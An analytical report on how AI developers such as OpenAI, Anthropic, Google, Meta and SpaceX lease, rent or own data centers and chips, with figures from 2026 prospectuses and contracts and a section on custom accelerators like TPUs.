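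The change also affected projects outside the United States. OpenAI paused a planned data center in Britain, blaming energy costs and regulation, but the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the only thing that had changed was OpenAI's financing environment. In Narvik, Norway, Microsoft took over a lease that OpenAI had planned to hold, and OpenAI agreed to rent the capacity from Microsoft. The site could still supply OpenAI with the same amount of compute.

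OpenAI most plausibly gave up its plan for its own data centers because of the cost of borrowing. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* goes further and reports that lenders refused to fund large construction projects for an unprofitable company. The account that lenders demanded a premium is more detailed and better explains why OpenAI kept negotiating for most of 2025. One person also told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because Microsoft was more creditworthy. OpenAI itself cites flexibility. In April it wrote that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve" and that what mattered was getting capacity online at scale and on time. The two explanations are compatible, though OpenAI would have had less reason to give up the plan if it could have borrowed as cheaply as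 Microsoft.

OpenAI also cut its projected compute spending through 2030 from about $1.4 trillion to roughly $600 billion in February 2026, then raised it to about $750 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. In April OpenAI announced that it had already secured more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, its original goal for 2029. Most of that capacity did not exist yet, since OpenAI had been using only 1.9 gigawatts worldwide four months earlier.

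Leadership of OpenAI's infrastructure teams changed repeatedly during this period. In *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset*, Oladimeji (2026) cites reporting that OpenAI split its compute staff in March into three groups, which handle data center design, partnerships with cloud and chip companies, and operation of the facilities it uses. Sachin Katti, who had joined from Intel in November 2025, took charge of all three. Peter Hoeschele, a central figure in Stargate, left for Meta with two colleagues. Chris Malone, the head of data centers since March 2025, had left by late August.

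In October OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju in charge of both compute and infrastructure, and Katti moved to an advisory role. Ruddarraju had run infrastructure at xAI and worked on training its Grok 3 model with 100,000 chips, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). xAI owned most of its compute, but Ruddarraju said the new job would require more time on the commercial side, where Katti had maintained OpenAI's partnerships.

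OpenAI still plans to build at least one data center campus of its own. In July 2026 it announced Project Camellia, a four-building campus on 1,400 acres in Effingham County, Georgia. w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) reports that OpenAI is designing and developing the site itself instead of leasing capacity from another operator. OpenAI is also contracting directly with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. At full size the project would cost more than $30 billion.

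OpenAI may still not own the Georgia campus. Katti said in July that the company was looking for partners to help finance and build it, and might run part of it itself, according to a Chinese-language report, 金融界's *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026). btw.media's *OpenAI plans 3.2GW Georgia data centre campus* also notes that the financing and operating model were still open. Constantin describes Georgia as the first site that OpenAI designed and led itself, which casts doubt on an earlier claim by Tom's Hardware that OpenAI has design authority over every campus it occupies. OpenAI is taking a larger part in design and power supply than it did at Abilene, whoever ends up owning the buildings.

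In November 2026, after the Democrats won control of Congress, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep expanding its data centers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

### The Ohio lease

The largest project under the new approach is the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease there for about 8 gigawatts of IT load, more than four times its total capacity at the end of 2025. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. OpenAI starts paying for each part only when SB Energy completes it.

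The 10 gigawatts in some headlines is the new power generation that SB Energy (2026) plans for the site. That is 1.25 watts of generation for each watt of computing equipment, close to the allowance Epoch AI makes for an efficient site. SiliconANGLE puts the cost at $33 billion for the planned power plant and $4.2 billion for the transmission lines.

OpenAI's credit alone was apparently not enough for a project this size. Nvidia is supporting the land, power and building costs for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and has an option on the other 3.75. Axios, citing a securities filing, reports that Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of "conditional lease and power payment obligations" to SB Energy. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy couldn't find another tenant. If SB Energy had to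 sell the site, Nvidia would also make up any shortfall in its value, up to $105 billion.

That figure is the most Nvidia could have to pay, and it would owe nothing if OpenAI kept up its payments. If the full amount applies to the first 4.25 gigawatts, it comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $12 billion per gigawatt for the building, land and utility works. The guarantee is probably larger because it also covers years of rent and electricity.

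Nvidia gets a large, long-term customer in return for guaranteeing the rent. The campus will host only Nvidia's computing equipment, so OpenAI can't use the lease to install AMD's chips or its own. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in OpenAI's landlord, SB Energy, whose existing investors include SoftBank and OpenAI itself.

Neither OpenAI nor SB Energy has disclosed who will own the chips. In its announcement, published by SB Energy, Nvidia describes itself as securing the space "to host NVIDIA compute" and OpenAI as the customer. OpenAI could buy the chips or lease them from an SPV, a cloud company or Nvidia itself. One generation of servers and networking for the whole campus would cost about $208 billion, based on Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $26 billion per gigawatt. Each generation installed over the 20 years could also have a different owner.

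The companies have not said who will administer the cluster either. SB Energy will operate "the data center", which could mean just the building and its power and cooling. Mitchell reports that OpenAI plans to build and operate the AI facility, which suggests that OpenAI will run the computers, and a direct lease makes that plausible. OpenAI has announced only that it will work with Nvidia on design, testing and commissioning, the checks before a system goes into service. It could still hire a contractor to administer the cluster day to day, or leave part of that work to a company that owns the chips. A stock-market prospectus would normally explain commitments this large, but OpenAI submitted its prospectus confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

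## How Anthropic began leasing chips and buildings directly

Anthropic, like OpenAI, submitted its prospectus confidentially in June 2026, but it published the document on October 26 and has since amended it. Forlini reports that the prospectus, a Form S-1, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. The prospectus also describes Anthropic Direct, the program under which Anthropic now leases chips and data center space without a cloud company in between.

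### Supply from the cloud companies

Amazon and Google rent compute to Anthropic and own shares in it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) dates their financing agreements to 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic ran on their clouds. Microsoft became a supplier in November 2025.

Anthropic greatly expanded its two older relationships, with Google and Amazon, in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post that relays the company's announcements, puts that deal at 5 gigawatts and Amazon's new capacity at up to 5 gigawatts. It also reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

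The prospectus gives the minimum that Anthropic must pay each cloud company. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google through July 2033, $110.0 billion for Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft through mid-2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts only after a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix, so a fall in demand for its model, Claude, would not release it. It can, however, cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

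Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts more than a dozen smaller cloud providers and data center firms that supply Anthropic besides Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, and puts Anthropic's total commitments at about 15 gigawatts. Anthropic's prospectus does not name all of these suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the prospectus with the suppliers' filings and found that Anthropic's commitment to Akamai, about $11.6 billion over seven years, appears only in Akamai's filings. CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic appears in neither company's filings, only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation.

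### Who does what under Anthropic Direct

By June 2026 Anthropic had signed over a dozen preliminary leases for US data centers that would supply more than 1 gigawatt, according to The US News' *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Anthropic reportedly planned then to lease the data centers and operate them itself. The program in the prospectus is more limited. Global Data Center Hub summarizes it as leasing chips directly and hosting them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for Anthropic. The first of these facilities opened in 2026.

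Anthropic's partners secure the land and power, but different companies may sign the lease. Near Baton Rouge, Louisiana, the former bitcoin miner Hut 8 is building a 330-megawatt campus that Fluidstack will lease and operate, while Anthropic supplies the TPUs. In September Anthropic was discussing leasing up to 1 gigawatt directly from a developer that Apollo controls, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. A direct tenant has a claim on the building even if it has a dispute with the operator, whereas in Louisiana Anthropic's position would depend on its contract with Fluidstack.

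Anthropic can get a dedicated building without paying for construction. At the planned Macquarie and GIC sites, it will pay only rent and local electricity costs (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). It carries some of the risk at other sites. It guaranteed up to $500 million of one landlord's power purchase contract, and it has publicly promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

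Broadcom is the main source of the chips, which Anthropic leases under two arrangements without holding title. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the rent in interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) explains that a special-purpose vehicle will buy some chips due from 2027 and lease them to Anthropic.

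Anthropic's control of the leased chips is still fairly secure. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults, according to Reuters reporting in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. SpaceX, by contrast, can end its rental to Anthropic on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The main danger is that Anthropic misses its own payments. Epoch AI notes that if Anthropic defaulted in the earlier Apollo and Blackstone deal, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

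Anthropic already controlled much of what ran on rented chips. Over several years it built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across different clouds. Anthropic Direct mainly adds control over which chips it uses and where they are installed. It is unclear who runs the cluster day to day, because Fluidstack's operations services could cover the building, the computers or both.

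### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason for leasing directly is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop rival AI models. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also learn about its business and plans from the compute it uses. The three companies are also its investors, distributors and customers, and Anthropic told investors in its September draft that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

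Leasing directly makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's cloud, but it still relies on Google's chips and money. Google co-designs the TPUs, so it would remain a supplier to any building that uses them, although it would no longer run the machines. Google and Amazon also help pay for the expansion. Zinner reports that Google has offered up to $20 billion in further financing, on conditions that include terms in some of Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, which it will release as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity milestones.

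A shortage of compute may have mattered just as much. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes this year's rush of contracts to unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork. Smaller developers give Anthropic access to sites that the big cloud providers missed or turned down. Parekh notes that current and former bitcoin miners hold grid connections at places like old aluminum smelters and failed hydrogen projects.

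Anthropic also expects "long-term economic advantages" from the program. That is plausible, because a direct lease avoids the cloud company's profit margin. But if Anthropic no longer needed a dedicated building, it would still have to pay for it, whereas a cloud company can rent idle machines to other customers.

### Buildings early, chips later

Anthropic limits that risk with a policy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Buildings and power take longer to arrange, and Anthropic buys compute only 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Waiting to commit to chips, the most expensive part of the data center, lets it see more of its demand first and perhaps get a newer generation.

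Anthropic has to guess its revenue years ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that buying too little compute could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

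Chips differ in the power and cooling they need, so Global Data Center Hub is probably too optimistic in suggesting that a building leased today could take whichever of the four chip families is ready when it opens. Anthropic can also postpone only some of its chip decisions, because it has already made many of them. By September it had about $161 billion of largely non-cancelable lease obligations for Broadcom-related equipment, and it has agreed to take more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

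### What the $482 million and $321 billion measure

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At the end of that period, it had about $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028.

In the same six months, Anthropic recorded $8.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expense, about 18 times what it spent on property and equipment. This is a fairer comparison than setting six months of property and equipment spending against years of future rent, which exaggerates the contrast.

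The $482 million is still good evidence that Anthropic owned few chips by the middle of the year. At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, it would have bought less than 20 megawatts of equipment, even if Anthropic had spent it all on that. Parekh writes that Anthropic is starting to buy TPUs outright, but any large purchases must have come after June or gone through another company.

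The $321.4 billion may include more than Anthropic Direct, because under US accounting rules a contract with a cloud company can count as a lease if it gives the customer control of specific equipment for a set period. Some of the total could therefore be for dedicated clusters in ordinary cloud companies' data centers.

### Why the published totals differ

The first public version of the prospectus left the total commitment blank, and reporters arrived at different figures. Anthropic supplied its own total on November 2 and raised it slightly on November 10. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the November 2 figure.

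| Amount | Date | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | June 30 | Fixed or minimum purchases | Global Data Center Hub |
| $321.4 billion | June 30 | Leases signed but not begun | Global Data Center Hub |
| About $245 billion | After June 30 | Further minimums from new or amended agreements | Global Data Center Hub |
| $518 billion | September draft | Contracts with six suppliers | KSL |
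| $542–567 billion | October 26 filing | $417 billion of commitments plus estimated TPU payments for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment | Purchase and lease obligations | Radar Digital |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment | Purchase and lease obligations | EconoTimes |

The September total, the easiest to reconstruct, consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom-related leases, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI and about $20 billion for AMD. The first four make up the 80% that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The total excludes smaller suppliers such as Akamai and includes the full value of the SpaceXAI contracts, even though either side can end them early.

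Several of these contracts then grew. The Google minimum rose to $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in November. Microsoft's rose to $44.9 billion, and the most that Anthropic might pay SpaceXAI rose to $120.5 billion. A total that combines one supplier's September figure with another's November figure would therefore not be correct for any date.

Forlini's figure includes an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for the later TPUs, which Anthropic leaves out of its own table because the price depends on how much capacity arrives. Forlini dates the other $417 billion to December 31, 2025. That date is probably wrong, because Global Data Center Hub gives purchase commitments and unstarted leases a combined total of only about $105 billion on that day.

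The better overall figure is $895.4 billion or $900.9 billion. The first three rows of the table add up to $832 billion, which is close to the November total, but this sum does not reconcile the figures because Anthropic paid some of the June commitments over the summer and, according to Global Data Center Hub, the filing's measures overlap.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is uncertain because it falls under agreements that can already be terminated or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing or a site. Only $4.3 billion of that uncertain portion is due in the 12 months after September 30. The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so Anthropic seems either to treat them as firm or to count only the months it can't cancel. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments under agreements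 without a fixed price.

### How much of Anthropic's capacity is direct

Neither Forlini nor Global Data Center Hub reports how Anthropic's capacity divides between direct leases and cloud service, but other figures give a rough limit. The direct share was at or near zero at the end of 2025, since the first direct facility had not opened. Measured AI, a newsletter that Parekh cites, projects that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts in 2026. Epoch AI expected Broadcom to deliver about 1 gigawatt of chips to Anthropic during the year. If all of those chips were running in direct facilities by December, they would make up about a fifth of the projected total. The actual share is probably lower because chips take months to install, though other directly leased chips could add to it.

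The remaining four-fifths or more includes whole clusters like Amazon's Indiana campus, so not all of it is ordinary cloud service. That campus and Amazon's Mississippi site together probably supplied 42% to 59% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimate of the total.

The direct share seems likely to grow, based on Anthropic's future payments. The minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up 31% of the $895.4 billion. Sean calculates that they average about $34 billion a year, nearly half of the $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 30. If the payments are spread fairly evenly, the three clouds' share of Anthropic's commitments will fall after the first year. The other 69% isn't all direct, though, because it includes rentals from neoclouds and probably from SpaceX.

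The 5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom could make the largest difference. Measured AI projects that Anthropic will have more than 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2028. If all of those TPUs went into direct facilities by then, they would make up to a third of that total.

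## Developers that own their data centers

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the compute that their AI labs use. They come closest to the full ownership that OpenAI considered and then largely gave up. But by late 2026, Google and SpaceX were also renting chips to competing developers, and Google and Meta were renting chips from other companies to add to their own.

### How Google divides its fleet

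Google uses its AI chips for Gemini, for search and advertising, and for cloud customers. Epoch AI can't tell which of these uses takes the most compute at the large hyperscalers. Choosing which advertisements to show takes more compute than one might expect, because many recommendation systems are now large transformers, the same kind of neural network as a language model.

Google Cloud gets about half of the machine learning compute. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the company weighs each use by its expected return, and that some investments pay off soon and fairly reliably while others, like the robotaxi company Waymo, take many years. Gemini supports all of these businesses. DeepMind's share therefore seems to depend on management's yearly decisions, and strong demand from Cloud customers could reduce it.

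Cloud's half of the fleet includes Gemini models that Google runs for business customers. DeepMind's total is therefore the other half, minus what search, advertising and similar products use, plus the Gemini work inside Cloud. If search and advertising used 20% of the fleet and Gemini for business customers used 10%, DeepMind's share would be 50 − 20 + 10, or 40%. Its share would exceed half only if the Gemini work inside Cloud were larger than the non-DeepMind work outside it, and Epoch AI guesses that it is smaller.

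Google has been adding capacity quickly as demand grows. MarketBeat reports that Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, about 60% of it on servers. *Alphabet Reports Strong Q2 With AI Momentum Driving Growth* (Whiting, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue was 82% higher than a year earlier.

In June 2026, SpaceX disclosed a contract to provide Google with about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with ordinary processors and memory, according to The News International's *SpaceX signs multi-year cloud deal with Google ahead of planned IPO* (2026). The deal is a small addition for Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute. Even if all the chips were GB200s, they would equal less than 6% of the fleet Google owned at the end of 2025. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that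 a Google Cloud spokesperson said the deal would help meet demand. This suggests that Google had promised customers more than it could supply from its own data centers.

### Why Meta rents as well

Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its chips roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then recruited researchers to Meta Superintelligence Labs with a promise of "industry-leading levels of compute", so the lab's share has probably risen since. Moving chips to the lab leaves fewer for recommendation systems, which could hurt Meta's advertising business, where the company credits AI with some of the recent growth.

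Starting in late 2025, Meta signed large cloud deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, which competes with Meta in both advertising and AI. Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more AI compute than it owns as those deals take effect. Meta has therefore moved against the supposed trend toward owning compute.

Meta is still expanding its own data center fleet and planning its Hyperion campus. Renting compute probably lets Meta supply its lab sooner than building would, without taking chips away from advertising. Meta has no cloud division, so if it builds too much, it can't easily rent the surplus to outside customers as Google can.

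### From Grok's data center to Anthropic's

xAI built its Colossus data centers for its own chatbot, Grok. It brought the first cluster online in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91 days, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, which puts the industry norm for a new 100-megawatt site at about two years. xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026. By the middle of the year SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute, up from 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

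SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said this was because the company didn't need all of its capacity, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. SpaceX told investors that it had enough compute for its own models and called the combination of using and renting out chips a "dual monetization strategy".

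The second explanation is that SpaceX had trouble using the site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had network delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site had aging networking equipment and several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas the newer sites use only Blackwell chips. Both problems matter for training a large model because thousands of chips must repeatedly exchange results, and the slowest ones hold up the rest.

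These accounts are more compatible than Constantin's article suggests. A site that SpaceX couldn't connect to its other campuses could be surplus for training the next Grok but still valuable for inference, because a small group of chips can answer each request. Anthropic planned to use the compute mainly for inference, while SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

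### The terms of the SpaceX contracts

Anthropic's first announcement covered more than 220,000 chips at Colossus 1. SpaceX's May 20 prospectus gave the price, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and included part of Colossus 2 in the deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total. The contracts then grew twice. The September terms in the table come from 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, a Chinese-language report based on Reuters.

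| Customer and date of disclosure | Payment | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | No waiting period mentioned |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The same, for about 325,000 chips | After the first three months |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Up to $84.5 billion in total | Most of the contract remains cancelable |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion; about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December | From January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
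| Google, June 2026 | $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in total | After December 31, 2026 |

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the October terms might run past May 2029. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would reach the $120.5 billion maximum only in the second half of that year. Google's notice date comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Google could also have canceled if SpaceX had failed to provide the chips by September 30, after a one-month grace period.

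Google pays about $8,400 a month for each of its 110,000 chips, more than twice the roughly $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. The most likely reason is that Google is getting newer hardware, since many of the chips Anthropic first rented were H100s and H200s.

SpaceX wanted the contracts to be easy to end. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". When staff at the US securities regulator asked whether SpaceX should publish the Anthropic agreements in full, SpaceX answered that its business did not depend substantially on them. Its lawyers cited the 90-day exit and argued that SpaceX could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

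Owning Colossus is valuable to SpaceX partly because the company can take the capacity back. The October terms weaken that right a little, because neither side can now give notice before January. The terms also make the published totals a poor guide to what SpaceX will earn. SiliconANGLE reports that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, though the Anthropic and Google deals alone would be worth about $75 billion if they ran to term. SpaceX probably counted only the months that its customers can't cancel.

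### A developer as its rival's operator

SpaceX now runs data centers for two of Grok's competitors. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so if Bloomberg is right, about half of that spending went to SpaceX. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity, because short-term compute costs more.

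Anthropic would struggle to replace that capacity quickly. SpaceX could end the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, before much of Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). A sudden exit is unlikely while Anthropic keeps paying, because SpaceX would lose a great deal of revenue. The risk would grow if SpaceX needed the chips for Grok or another customer offered more for them.

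Renting out compute has already changed how SpaceX treats its own AI work. In the second quarter, the new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of its AI division's $2.56 billion in revenue. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has warned engineers that wasting chips is a firing offense and has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. Musk also suggested that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

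Udinmwen says that rentals to Anthropic and Google make up more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That seems too high for the third quarter, when Anthropic supplied about a third and Google had not yet begun making full payments. But it does fit the contracts' full rates, at which the two companies would pay about $12 billion a quarter, compared with the roughly $9.5 billion that all other customers paid SpaceX in the third quarter.

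SpaceX is still developing AI. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed the Anthropic deal, according to the filing that Willison quotes, and it has agreed to buy the maker of the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. Its chips are also still in demand. Musk said in late November that Google wanted more capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026).

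Colossus 2 complicates operator-based enforcement because SpaceX is both a developer and a supplier there. SpaceX could be the outside check that Heim and colleagues had in mind for Anthropic's part of the site, but it would be reporting on itself for Grok's part. Its incentives to report Anthropic are also mixed, since a competitor might be quick to report a violation, but a landlord that gets a third of its revenue from one tenant might prefer not to look closely.

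### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon also train models, including Microsoft's MAI series and Amazon's Nova. Epoch AI presumes that their labs, which are less advanced, use much less compute than Google's and Meta's. But it knows little about the size of the Microsoft and Amazon labs, and it says elsewhere that both could have a lot of compute because their parent companies are so large.

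Their in-house labs may give both companies a reason to favor their own models over their tenants'. For now, the tenants are a far more obvious source of business, since OpenAI and Anthropic have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to the two clouds. If either company's lab caught up with the leaders, that company would be in SpaceX's position, with its own researchers and its largest customers competing for the same chips.

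### Who owns the compute of Chinese developers

Public estimates are much less detailed for China. Epoch AI puts all Chinese owners into a single category and infers their total largely from chip type, counting Huawei's Ascend chips and the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls. This method can show roughly how much compute Chinese companies bought in total, but not how much each one has.

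Like Google, the largest Chinese developers (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok) train their own models, run large consumer services and sell cloud computing. They can therefore operate data centers for smaller Chinese developers while reporting on their own training only to themselves.

DeepSeek is a much smaller company, but it also began with compute owned within its corporate group. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it in 2023, had already built AI clusters for its trading research. DeepSeek therefore started out more integrated than OpenAI or Anthropic, which had to rent compute from the beginning. It is also reportedly planning a data center based on Huawei's chips.

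An international rule that relied on American cloud companies would not cover most of this capacity. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, where only the Chinese government could compel an operator to keep records or refuse service. Chinese developers can also rent from data centers abroad, whose operators could identify them, but a developer could avoid the rule by using its compute in China instead. The rule would therefore need China's participation to work. The owners of smuggled chips would be especially hard to identify.

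### Owners that are also customers

Most of the large owners also rent AI compute. The table lists the main rentals that companies have disclosed or the press has reported.

| Company | Rents compute to | Rents compute from |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | SpaceX |
| Meta | No cloud division | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| SpaceX | Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI | Oracle, at least through 2024 (as xAI) |
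| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | CoreWeave and other neoclouds |

Some of these rentals could form chains. Google could use SpaceX's chips to serve a Google Cloud customer, much as Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. SpaceX would then know that Google was using the chips but might not know which developer Google was serving, while Google would know the developer but not run the data center. A rule that sorted companies into operators and customers would put Google in both groups, so the rule would have to assign duties separately for each site and contract and specify which company in the chain must identify the final user.

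## Custom chips: TPU, Trainium, MTIA and others

According to Epoch AI, Google owns more AI compute than any other company, mainly because it designs its own chip, the TPU. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also designed custom accelerators, which are AI chips designed by or for one large user. Designing chips extends vertical integration one stage further up the supply chain than owning a data center, but a chip's designer may not be its owner or main user. Google now sells TPUs to companies whose models compete with Gemini, and the first chip OpenAI designed is due to go into use at Microsoft.

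### From specification to finished chip

A custom accelerator begins with its user's specification. For Jalapeño, a chip announced in June 2026, OpenAI's engineers based the architecture on how the company's models run, including the calculations they repeat most and the data they move in and out of memory. Broadcom, the design partner, turned the architecture into a physical layout for manufacturing and supplied the networking. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the boards and racks. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and credits its own models with speeding up part of the work.

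TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, usually makes custom AI chips too. It prints many copies of a chip design on a silicon wafer, cuts them apart, and mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a packaging process called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of that memory.

A company with its own chip design can decide what the next generation will do, but it still needs the same factory and the same memory as its competitors. Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point*, a blog post from a company that sells data center services, estimates that demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer production is about three times the supply. That number is rough, but Google seems to be short of its own chips. One analyst quoted by Epoch AI said Google has to install large numbers of Nvidia chips because it doesn't have enough TPUs to fill its data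 centers.

The design partner is easier to replace than the factory. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) reports that Broadcom designed the training version of Google's newest TPU and MediaTek designed the inference version. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Google is also negotiating with a third designer, Marvell, and suggests that using several partners strengthens Google's bargaining position. Broadcom is OpenAI's only design partner so far. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said companies that want to lead in AI should not rely on someone else's chip. But companies that hire Broadcom to reduce their dependence on Nvidia come to rely more on Broadcom.

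### Why a custom chip can be cheaper

Training or running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Nvidia's chips have circuits for this, but they also have to support a wide range of other programs. A TPU gives more of its area to a grid of simple multipliers, which pass results directly to their neighbors instead of sending them to memory and back. This saves energy and space.

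The owner can also fit the chip to its own models. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that Google sized the on-chip memory in its inference chip to hold the KV cache, a model's running record of the text it has already processed. Google set the training chip's network speed to suit models with trillions of parameters.

Custom chips also avoid Nvidia's profit margin, though their owners still pay a smaller margin to a design partner. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough cost comparison. Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on about 2 million TPU chips in 2025, or $6,000 to $6,500 each. It received about as many in 2024, and its TPU fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, so an average TPU had slightly less computing power than one H100. The 2025 chips were newer than average, so counting each as one H100 is a cautious assumption.

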